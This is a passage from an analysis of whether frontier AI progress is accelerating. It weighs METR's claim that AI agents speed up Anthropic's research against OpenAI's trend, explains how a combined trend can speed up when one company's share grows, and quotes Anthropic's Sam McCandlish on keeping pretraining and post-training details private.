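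OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if such assistance can double a company's pace, OpenAI should eventually show a second acceleration too. According to nostalgebraist, it had not done so by November. GPT-6 Astra's September score was less than 2 points above Epoch AI's existing trend for the frontier. This is only moderate evidence against METR's explanation, because OpenAI's agents may help with less of its research, or the effect may take longer to appear in released models.

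Generalising from Anthropic to the whole industry is also risky, because a combined trend can speed up when its makeup changes. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, combined growth went from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in 2026. Neither company had to grow faster to produce this increase. The capability frontier can speed up in the same way when a company with a steeper trend takes the lead.

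Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how its pretraining and reinforcement learning each improved before and after October 2025. In a reply to METR reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised an Anthropic analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". But he defended withholding exactly what is driving the acceleration, saying the information is commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. For the same reasons, Anthropic's analysis is unlikely to separate the gains from pretraining and post-training.
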